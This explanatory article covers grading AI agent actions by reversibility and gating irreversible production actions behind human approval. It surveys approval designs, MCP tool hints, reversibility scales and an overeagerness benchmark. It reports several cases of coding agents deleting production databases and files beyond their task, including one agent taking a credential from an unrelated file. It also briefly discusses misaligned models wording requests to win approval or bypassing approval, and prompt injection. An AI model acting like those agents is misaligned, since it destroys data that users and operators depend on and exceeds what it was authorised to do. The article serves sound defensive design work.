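# Grading AI agent actions by destructiveness and reserving irreversible production actions for human approval

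## AI agent actions, environments and the approval rule

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database client or a cloud provider's control interface. These tools act on real files, databases and servers, so an agent's mistake can erase records, stop a service or send private information to strangers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) includes a case in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything.

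Organisations that give agents this kind of access often grade each action by how reversible it is. The usual rule is that an agent may take reversible actions alone, but a human must approve irreversible actions in production, meaning the live systems and data that customers or the organisation depend on. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "irreversible", "production" and "approve".

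### How a tool call takes effect

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program reads that text, runs the operations it names and feeds the results back. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes this cycle. The agent receives a goal, reasons over its context (the text the model has in front of it), selects a tool and arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it decides it has met the goal. Each choice of tool and arguments is a tool call, one request to run a named operation on a named thing.

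Engineers can review an ordinary automation script before it runs, but nobody writes an agent's sequence of calls in advance. The agent's next step depends on the model, the instructions and everything it has read so far, which may include a log line planted by an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a system that pursues underspecified objectives and makes its own plans. Controls on agents therefore tend to work on one action at a time.

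There can be very little software between an agent's tool call and its effect. In OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, a registry matches each call to ordinary code that edits the file, starts the process or fetches the web page (Bui, 2026, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*). Other agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting a model to tools on separate servers through an application called the host. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two points at which a person can stop an MCP call. The host can prompt the user before it forwards the call, or the server can send a question back through the host. The standard recommends that a human be able to deny calls but does not enforce this, and most of the open-source hosts examined in the paper forward ordinary calls with no approval step by default.

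Podala Narasimha follows one call through a much more guarded design, for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An alert reports rising errors in the checkout service of a production payments system. The agent has a second, read-only agent summarise the logs, then proposes to restart the service. A gateway, which handles all the agent's calls, checks the request against a policy, identifies it as a disruptive operation in production and suspends it. An on-call engineer sees who made the request, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change, and approves it. The approval covers only that call and expires. The gateway then forwards the call to a tool server, which holds the credentials that the agent lacks. Kubernetes checks the request against its own rules, and the service restarts.

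Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of this design, so the example only shows how the parts are arranged. The gateway is the approval step, where execution stops until someone or something other than the agent allows it to continue.

### Development, staging and production

Software teams run several copies of their systems, called environments. Developers write and test code in development, often on their own computers. Staging is a copy that resembles the live system as closely as the team can manage, used for a last check before release. Production is the system that customers use. Changes move through the environments in that order so that the team can find faults before they affect customers. If a fault still reaches production, the team can roll back the release.

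The environment also affects whether anyone can undo a mistake. A developer who runs a delete command on a test database can usually refill it from a script. The same command can be irreversible in production, where the database holds orders that customers placed this morning and there may be no other record of them.

Teams separate environments with different networks, accounts and passwords, but the separation is imperfect. Code under test sometimes connects to the production database. An agent working on a staging task may find a credential that works on production systems, as happened at the software company PocketOS (described in the next section). For the approval rule, an action therefore belongs to the environment whose state it changes, regardless of where the agent runs.

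### Destructive, irreversible, severe and unauthorised actions

These four words name separate properties, and an action can have any of them without the others. People who write about agent safety use the words loosely, sometimes interchangeably.

A destructive action deletes or overwrites existing state, rather than reading it or adding to it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project makes the same distinction in one of the labels that authors can attach to their tools, which separates destructive changes from additive ones. Deleting a file is destructive, but if there is a good backup, it is also recoverable, perhaps within minutes.

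An irreversible action has effects that nobody can undo or make good. Sending an email is the standard example. It destroys nothing and is purely additive in MCP's terms, but the sender cannot make the recipient forget the message. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by reversibility, and it counts the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible even where the sender can still delete the stored message. Compensable actions are not irreversible, because a further action can make good their effects at a known, limited cost. For example, a wrong card charge can be refunded, although Waghmare and Sufi caution that having a refund command does not prove that it deals with every consequence.

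Severity is the amount of harm an action does, including temporary harm. Suppose an agent sets the number of running copies of the checkout service to zero. This deletes no customer data, and one more command restores the copies, but nobody can pay until someone runs it. Podala Narasimha forbids agents from performing this operation outright.

Blast radius is a related term for how much state, and how many people, an action affects if it is wrong. Some systems score it. In an example from *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), an agent trying to fix a slow network proposes a new firewall rule. The rule is an addition that an engineer could remove in seconds, but it scores high because it changes how exposed the production network is. If the rule would open the system to the whole internet, the request goes to human review.

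An action is unauthorised if the person with the right to decide has not agreed to it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes in Australia, took another customer off a waiting list to get its user a place. The user had not approved that, and the agent could not put the other customer back. The removal was irreversible only if the gym's staff could not do so either.

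Technical permission to take an action does not mean the action is authorised either. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical case of an agent with broad rights to install software patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its access rights allow it, although the insider had no authority to order the deletion.

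Published work does not keep to these meanings. Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, but also if it can send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so a tool that sends a harmless-looking email counts too. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for agents in a company's security operations centre, gives disconnecting a computer from the network as an example of an irreversible step. But someone can reconnect the computer. The step is dangerous because work stops in the meantime, which is a matter of severity rather than reversibility.

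If a policy defines its terms strictly, an agent could send any email under a rule that restricts only destructive actions, or switch off the checkout page under one that restricts only irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi state explicitly that reversibility cannot replace limits on severity or authorisation, and the approval rule works only as one control among several.

### The rule and its three parts

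The most official version of the rule comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who want organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. They also want checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are resetting systems, network egress (sending data out of the network) and deleting critical records. System designers or operators, never the agent, are meant to decide when approval is necessary. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for clear approval points for higher-risk activities.

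Unlike the everyday approval rule, that version depends on impact as well as reversibility, and its passage on human approval does not single out production. The same guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice strictly would have few irreversible production actions to approve.

Any working version of the rule has to settle three things. The first is the action's class, a grade that determines whether the agent may run it alone, must ask, or may not run it. The environment can then raise or lower the demand. Finally there has to be an approver. Podala Narasimha's policy shows how the first two combine:

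| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Runs alone | Runs alone | Runs alone |
| Propose a change for review | Runs alone | Runs alone | Runs alone; a human decides whether to merge it |
| Change something directly | Runs alone | Runs, with notice to people | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

The bottom row is stricter than the usual rule in every environment. Agents have to ask before they delete anything even in development, and in production they may not delete at all. To get a live service deleted, an agent has to open a pull request, which is a proposed edit to the system's configuration that a colleague reviews and merges. A human still decides, but with the change written out and no agent paused waiting for an answer.

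The approver varies more than any other part of the rule. In the checkout example, it is an engineer on call. *SENTINEL-RL* requires human approval only for its top tier. Reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, runs automatically once a second model has checked the reasoning. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. OpenDev lets its user choose between manual, semi-automatic and automatic approval.

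A policy also has to cover the case where nobody answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a general design for governing agents in companies, approval lets the action continue, rejection ends it, and a timeout either ends it or leaves it on hold, as the organisation chooses. Never treating a timeout as approval is a design decision, and a system can easily be built to do the opposite.

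### Older forms of the rule

Operations teams have long written a plan for each significant change to production and had it approved before deployment, sometimes after a rehearsal. The approval rule extends this practice to AI agents. Reviewers have days to read a change plan, but an agent can produce a request every few seconds, each without a plan to explain it.

Two-person authorisation is older still. Banks open a safe-deposit box with two keys, and nuclear forces require two people to launch a weapon. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes this idea among its eight design principles for computer security, as "separation of privilege". If different people hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Requiring a person to approve an agent's proposed action gives similar protection only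 if that person judges independently. If an engineer sees only the agent's own account of the action, their approval adds little protection.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the approval step a "prescript", a rule that someone had to follow before gaining access to an object, which made room for human judgment about whether the access was necessary. They also warned that a safeguard against mistakes offers little protection if its user can deliberately bypass it. An instruction in an agent's prompt to ask first is therefore much weaker than a gateway that holds the credentials.

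The principle most directly relevant to agents is fail-safe defaults, credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. A system should start from no access and list the conditions that permit it, instead of allowing everything and listing what to forbid. The argument is that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

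For agents, the principle favours listing actions known to be reversible over listing dangerous commands. The classifier that Waghmare and Sufi tested follows it by treating any unrecognised call as irreversible. Similarly, a tool with no MCP labels counts as destructive. Yao and colleagues further conclude that a component that cannot get confirmation should refuse to act.

All of this assumes that refusal is safe, which Massacci, of the University of Trento, has questioned. Refusing a request to read a file usually is safe. But an agent that is not allowed to restart a failing checkout service leaves it failing until the engineer wakes up, and an agent that has to stop halfway through moving a database may leave the records split between the old location and the new one.

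## How agents come to delete data nobody asked them to delete

Most reported deletions began with a routine task. The agent misjudged what it was working on, or what it was allowed to do, and had enough access to destroy something valuable. PocketOS is the best-documented case because both the customer and its cloud provider published accounts. Those accounts disagree in places, and many news reports give an outcome that turned out to be wrong.

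### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The next day PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the steps:

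1. An agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is the storage that holds a database's files on Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
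4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway did so without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. This took nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but Crane had evidently not planned for this. The newest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

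Neither Crane nor Railway has explained how a staging task led to the deletion of a production volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Even if it had guessed correctly, it would have deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete.

In Railway's statement on the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the company had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data again. Crane confirmed the recovery in an April 27 post on X, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

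Crane also said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper gave ABC News a similar figure (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Cooper counted the half hour from when his team connected with Crane. Crane had tagged Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Crane still did not know whether recovery was possible.

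Several published accounts omit Railway's later recovery of the data. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, says data from the months since the last backup was permanently lost, and Techzine reported that recent data could not be fully recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists significant data loss and doesn't mention the recovery. All three match what Crane believed on April 25, before Railway found the data. Jacobs also says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of a test environment, but Crane, the only first-hand source on the task, said it was in staging.

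The data survived because Railway keeps a further set of backups at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up any. Abdelwahab explained that the agent's request also deleted the records that pointed to the backups, so they looked unavailable on the customer's screen. The deletion was not irreversible by the definition in the previous section, but Crane had no way of knowing that and could not have restored the data himself. An organisation has to grade an action by what it can restore on its own in the time it has, so PocketOS would have had to treat this deletion as irreversible.

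Crane and Railway still disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token effectively gave full access. Abdelwahab answered that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but he conceded that the creation process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. A token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion. However, Crane thought his token could only manage domains, and none of the tokens Abdelwahab describes is limited to one kind of operation.

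Railway's changes mostly delay when deletions take effect. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and gave the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer.

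PocketOS lacked a narrow token, a delay before deletion, a backup that it could reach itself, and an approval step outside the agent. A narrow token would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have let Crane cancel it. An approval step would have helped less than it seems to, because a request to delete a staging volume that was blocking the agent's work would have contained the same wrong guess, and Crane might well have agreed to it.

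### Other deletions, and one that probably was not an agent's

The Replit deletion came nine months earlier, in July 2025. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, who was using the agent in a coding experiment. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" and later said the data had been restored, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. The database still accepted the agent's commands despite the code freeze. During the freeze, the agent should not have had credentials that could change the live database.

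A case from July 2026 involved a less obvious command. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website and connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems by itself.

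The agent ran a command in Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with a program's code. To compare two versions of a structure, the command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions. Two tables disappeared because the instructions did not include them. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, although the developer could restore most of the information from backups and other sources.

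Antipov blames both the agent's error and the way the developer had set up access. The agent worked directly on the live database, with no separate test copy, no restricted role and no confirmation before dangerous commands. To help here, a confirmation would have had to check the address the agent supplied, because the command's name, "diff", suggests that it only compares things. Prisma has removed its part of the hazard in version 8, which has no shadow database and no command for resetting one. The company presents this as a response to agents that keep wiping production databases.

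In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent had been asked to rebuild a testing environment for software that analyses stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the test folder contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the working files and deleted what it found. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. The project had no copy on another machine, and nothing restricted which folders the agent could reach. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that all of this comes from one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, so it is weaker evidence than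 the PocketOS record.

In the most recent case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he recovered everything from a Dropbox backup. The agent could delete files, although the task only required editing them.

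An investigation by the Swedish broadcaster TV4 found that human error at the production company Mastiff, not AI, caused the loss of the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige* in October 2026, as The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* recounts. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, gives the same conclusion. News sites had widely reported that an AI agent deleted the series, after anonymous sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that Mastiff had let an agent into its server. TV4 at first said that it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Before TV4 announced the investigation's finding, its programme director said that no AI agent had acted by itself and that the main problem was a failed backup.

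Some doubt remains, because TV4 had an interest in an explanation that would attract little attention and reached its conclusion within a day. But its statement is on the record, while the claim that an agent was responsible comes from people *Aftonbladet* did not name. The case should not count as an agent deletion unless better evidence appears. Whether a person or an agent deleted the material, there was no working backup. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to start again, and TV4 moved the premiere from November 22 to some time in 2027.

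### What an agent's "confession" can show

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive action without being asked, and not read Railway's documentation. Crane called this a written confession and put it in his title, and most news reports also called it a confession. The agents in the Supabase and Baude cases also said the damage was their fault.

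Such messages are useful warnings. The Supabase agent interrupted its progress reports to write that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that the database was gone. Baude also learned of his loss from the agent. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help. These two agents did stop, which probably let recovery start sooner.

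An agent's account of what it did has to be checked against the logs. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, Railway customer danniel-porto (2026) wrote that Railway's agent had erased a volume, created a new one and advised him to fetch a backup. Railway's support bot replied that his own screenshots showed both changes as "discarded", so Railway had never carried them out. If that reply is right, the volume was never erased.

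An agent's account of its actions is least reliable about why it took them. A language model explains an action using the text available to it, including its instructions, the earlier commands and the question. It can correctly repeat that it sent a deletion request, but it has no dependable way to look up what produced the request, so "I guessed" is a plausible story based on the transcript. If the transcript also contains a list of rules and messages from an upset owner, an admission of guilt is the natural reply, whether or not the rules had much to do with the error.

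The PocketOS confession has an example of this. The agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them, and said it had broken that rule. But git is a program for tracking versions of files, and the agent's request to Railway was not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover the request. Deleting the volume was arguably much worse than anything the rule mentioned, and a careful person would have understood the rule's purpose and applied it. Still, the agent described a gap in its instructions as a violation of them. A company that believed the confession might conclude that it needed a more obedient model, when it also needed a better rule or, better still, a control that does not depend on the wording of a prompt.

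Finding the cause requires the full log of what the agent read and did. Ideally, investigators would also rerun the same agent many times in the same situation with one thing changed, such as the stray token removed. No published account of these cases includes such a test.

### Four possible causes

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might do something harmful. It may be overeager, understanding what the user wants but going further than the user authorised. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, file or log. Or the model itself may be misaligned, pursuing an aim that its developers and users did not intend.

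The PocketOS deletion seems to combine overeagerness with an honest mistake. The agent went beyond its task when it took a token from an unrelated file and deleted storage to get past an error, and it was apparently also wrong about which environment it was deleting from. The Supabase deletion looks more like a plain mistake, because the developer had given the agent free rein over the database and the agent misused a tool. The cases of the junctions and Baude's notes look like mistakes too. Nothing in the published accounts suggests planted instructions or a misaligned model.

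That is fairly weak evidence against them. An attacker's text would appear only in the logs, which nobody has published, and a misaligned model could write the same apology as a careless one. Still, ordinary error explains these cases well enough. None of the agents is known to have hidden anything, and none obviously gained from the deletion.

The cause of a deletion affects what an approval step can do. A person can refuse an overeager agent's request, as long as the agent has to ask. A mistaken agent passes its mistake on to the approver without intending to deceive. An attacker who plants instructions can word the request so that it appears to serve the user's goal. A misaligned model might word its request to get approval, or look for a route that does not require it. A policy based only on the deletions reported so far would handle overeager and mistaken agents well, but would be less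 prepared for planted instructions and misaligned models.

### How often agents go too far in tests

Qu and colleagues built a benchmark, Overeager-Bench, to measure agents' overeager actions on harmless requests. Earlier tests mostly checked whether an agent finished its task or resisted an attacker. An agent can pass both kinds of test and still delete something it should have left alone.

In the benchmark, an action is overeager if it meets two conditions. It must fall outside what the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. It must also either change something, such as a file or a running program, or read from a place marked in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. This definition is much broader than deletion, so the benchmark's figures are not deletion rates.

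Qu and colleagues' main example is a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk (a scratch file and a file that Apple computers create automatically), and two are project files (a readme and some notes). The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a production database and an outside service. A cautious agent deletes the two junk files and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. Three of the four agents they tried on the folder destroyed `.env.old`. A conventional test would have counted the job as a success because the junk was gone.

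The example also shows that it is hard to predict a command's consequences from its form. Deleting `.env.old` takes the same command as deleting the scratch file. To see the difference, the agent would have to open `.env.old`, or at least wonder why somebody had kept it.

The full benchmark has 500 such scenarios. The researchers started with situations that experts had designed from security guidelines and reported incidents, then varied the wording, the files and the clarity of the limits. They ran a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted player through each candidate scenario. They kept a scenario only if each bolder player set off every trap that the more cautious ones did, and the overeager player set off at least one that the cautious player avoided. This removed scenarios in which caution makes no difference. When they tested the agents, they recorded both shell commands and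 edits made with built-in tools, which don't pass through the shell.

Across about 7,500 runs, the study compared four agent products and six models. Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch. On the scenarios compared, Claude Code took no overeager actions with the passage, but its rate was 17.1% without it. The exact percentage is uncertain because the reported significance level fits about a dozen scenarios out of seventy or so, but removing the passage raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model tested across several products.

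Qu and colleagues treat this result as a warning to test designers: if the prompt spells out the limits, the agent only has to check its actions against a list, and the test no longer measures whether it can work out the limits itself. The result is also mildly good news for people who use agents, because a sentence or two about scope removed the problem in that comparison. But users rarely list everything that is off limits. Crane had written safety rules for his project, and evidently did not think to include one about tokens in unrelated files.

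Overeager rates also differed between products. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI let the agent continue by default and had rates of 5.4% to 27.7%, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% in one product to 27.7% in another. Changing the product made a larger difference than changing the model, which shifted the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points within a single product.

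This comparison is the best evidence so far that asking first reduces overeager actions, but it does not isolate the effect of asking, because the products also differ in their instructions and tools. The overeagerness score does not depend on whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that did nothing would score zero, the best score. A product that asks often may therefore do well partly because it does less. The comparison also does not measure what happens when the person answering is tired. Someone who approves every request would undo much of the reduction in overeager actions.

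The scoring seems reasonably sound. When the researchers had a sample of 50 runs relabelled, agreement was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement), and the automatic rules had missed none of the overeager runs in the sample.

### Why the ordinary rate is unknown

These percentages don't measure how often an agent will overstep in normal work. Every scenario in the benchmark contains a trap, because its makers rejected those without one, but in many ordinary tasks the agent can't reach anything valuable that it shouldn't touch. The makers also chose scenarios for variety, not to match how often each situation arises. Finally, the researchers ran the agents with permission checks switched off, as only some users do.

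The rate of lasting damage in ordinary use would be roughly the share of tasks with a trap in them, multiplied by the chance that the agent falls into it and the chance that nobody can then repair the damage. The benchmark estimates only the second of these. If, for illustration, one task in a hundred had a trap, an agent with a 17.1% chance of falling into it would overstep about once in 600 tasks. If only one task in ten thousand had a trap, it would overstep about once in 58,000. Nobody has published figures that would show which is closer. The chance that the damage can't be repaired depends almost entirely on the organisation's backups.

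News reports have the opposite problem, because they describe real damage but don't show how much agent work causes none. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that AI agents now create 60% of the new databases at Supabase, the company that hosted the database wiped in July. The few published disasters could be a tiny fraction of that activity. Many more disasters may also go unreported, since a company that loses data and quietly restores it has little reason to tell a reporter.

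Counting the reports that do appear gives unreliable totals. Tom's Hardware included the Swedish series in its list of agent deletions in November, weeks after TV4 had denied the report. A tally of complaints on Railway's forum would include the deletion that Railway said had never happened. Dozens of articles cover the single PocketOS incident, and several get the outcome wrong.

We also don't know how often people delete data by mistake, so we can't tell whether agents are more dangerous with a database than the people they replace, or only faster. In January 2026 another Railway customer admitted in *URGENT* to accidentally running a Prisma reset command on a production database from the wrong project (grovertb, 2026). It wiped real users' data, and the customer's free plan included no automatic backups. The Supabase agent made a very similar error six months later, but newspapers don't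 cover such errors when a person makes them.

Cloud providers often cannot count the deletions agents make, because their records don't show who sent each request. Railway's systems treated the PocketOS deletion like one from a person's command line or an automated script, because the token was valid and did not show that an agent was using it. An organisation that gives its agents their own credentials can at least count how many deletions they attempt and how many it later has to reverse.

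## Sorting actions into classes by whether they can be undone

As the `.env.old` example showed, it's impossible to tell from the form of a command whether anyone can repair its effects. A policy therefore has to grade actions by what the repair would take. Researchers published several such scales in 2026. These researchers mostly agree on how to grade reading data and permanently destroying it, but disagree on many of the actions in between.

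### The five classes R0 to R4

The scale by Waghmare and Sufi is the most detailed. It has a recovery test and a default policy for each class:

| Class | Recovery test | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing external, within a stated boundary | The agent acts alone |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put a recorded earlier state back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | The agent acts, then tells someone |
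| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | The agent asks, or uses a budget that someone approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. The class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things | The agent asks every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or make good | The agent never acts alone |

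A person may still authorise an R4 action, so a human decides on both R3 and R4 actions. By default, the software that Waghmare and Sufi released requires human approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions, and leaves R0 and R1 to the permission rules of the agent's host. Separating R3 from R4 is worthwhile only if an organisation handles them differently, for example by letting the on-call engineer approve R3 actions and refusing all R4 actions.

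R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking, so its conditions are strict. Exact restoration has three requirements:

1. There is a full record of the earlier state, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

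An audit log may record the details needed to undo an action without ensuring that the agent can undo it or that undoing it would reverse its effects. Suppose an agent closes a customer's account by mistake. The log holds all the old details, but only support staff can reopen accounts, and the customer has already moved to a competitor.

The PocketOS deletion did not meet the second requirement. In hindsight it belongs in R3, because recovery required Railway's staff, but PocketOS would have had to plan for R4.

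### Decisions that any scale needs

Grading an action takes more than a table of classes, because two careful people can apply the same definitions to different things. Waghmare and Sufi settle in advance several questions about what the definitions apply to.

A call's grade is based on what happens if it succeeds as requested. A malfunctioning tool might do anything, so allowing for malfunctions would put every call in the top class. The grade also depends on the actor and the environment, so a change may be R1 for an administrator and R3 for an agent that lacks the rights to reverse it. Finally, the grade is based on the call's consequences instead of the object it leaves behind. For example, people who read a public post still know what it said after it is deleted.

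If a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class. An organisation can lower a grade if it records a reason, except where the call discloses information to outsiders.

Notifications are harder to classify. Editing a shared ticket may send an automatic email to everyone who follows it, including customers. Waghmare and Sufi grade a deliberate message to outsiders as R4, but when a notification is only a side effect, they grade the underlying change. Without that exception, many ordinary edits in shared software would need approval. But an automatic email is also irreversible once someone has read it, and Waghmare and Sufi accept that the boundary between the two cases needs clearer guidance.

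### What other schemes record

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has let authors attach four optional labels, called hints, to their tools. The protocol's reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, defines them. The read-only hint indicates whether a tool leaves its environment unchanged. The destructive hint, described earlier, separates destructive changes from additive ones. The idempotent hint marks a tool that has no additional effect if the agent calls it again with the same arguments. The open-world hint marks a tool that deals with an unpredictable set of outside things, such as web pages.

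If a tool's author leaves the hints out, the client (the program that uses the tool) should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

The last two hints add information that R0 to R4 lack. An agent that loses its connection during a payment can safely try again only if the payment tool is idempotent. An open-world tool may return text that contains an attacker's instructions. But none of the hints indicates whether an undo exists, who may use it or what it takes. The hints are also unverified claims by the tool's author. The Model Context Protocol project warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so clients must not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. By March 2026, five proposals for further labels or related features were open, including labels for secrets and unsafe output.

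Banks already control who may do what, and the scheme in Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, follows those controls. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. The paper, a working draft, has twelve classes:

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score or simulate | Not applicable |
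| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo or a draft filing | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Full |
| A5 Write internally | Add case notes, open a pull request | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partial |
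| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, give another agent credentials | Amplifies risk |

A bank lists which classes of action each agent may and may not use, then checks both lists against the agent's actual permissions. It also has to grade what a group of agents can do together. If one agent retrieves account details, another builds a transaction and a third submits it, the group can move money even though no single agent can.

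A11 and A12 are the most useful additions, because they cover actions that enlarge what an agent can do next. An administrator can withdraw a credential in seconds, but the agent may already have used it. The classes are coarse, though. A11 treats every production deployment as irreversible, even a spelling correction that the team could roll back in minutes. The classes also aren't ordered purely by reversibility. Blocking a card is easier to undo than telling a customer something false, but it is one class higher.

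Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, started from a different problem, which is what an agent should do if its user changes their mind halfway through a task. They have four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file, don't change the world.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. Running the action and then its inverse leaves everything as it was.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leaves things acceptable under the user's new wishes. An example is cancelling a ticket for a fee.
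- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

The approach comes from "sagas", a 1987 technique for long database transactions that pairs each step with a step to compensate for it.

"Idempotent" means something different here than in MCP, where deleting a file is idempotent because deleting it again has no further effect. Anyone who matched the two schemes by name would put deletions in the safest class.

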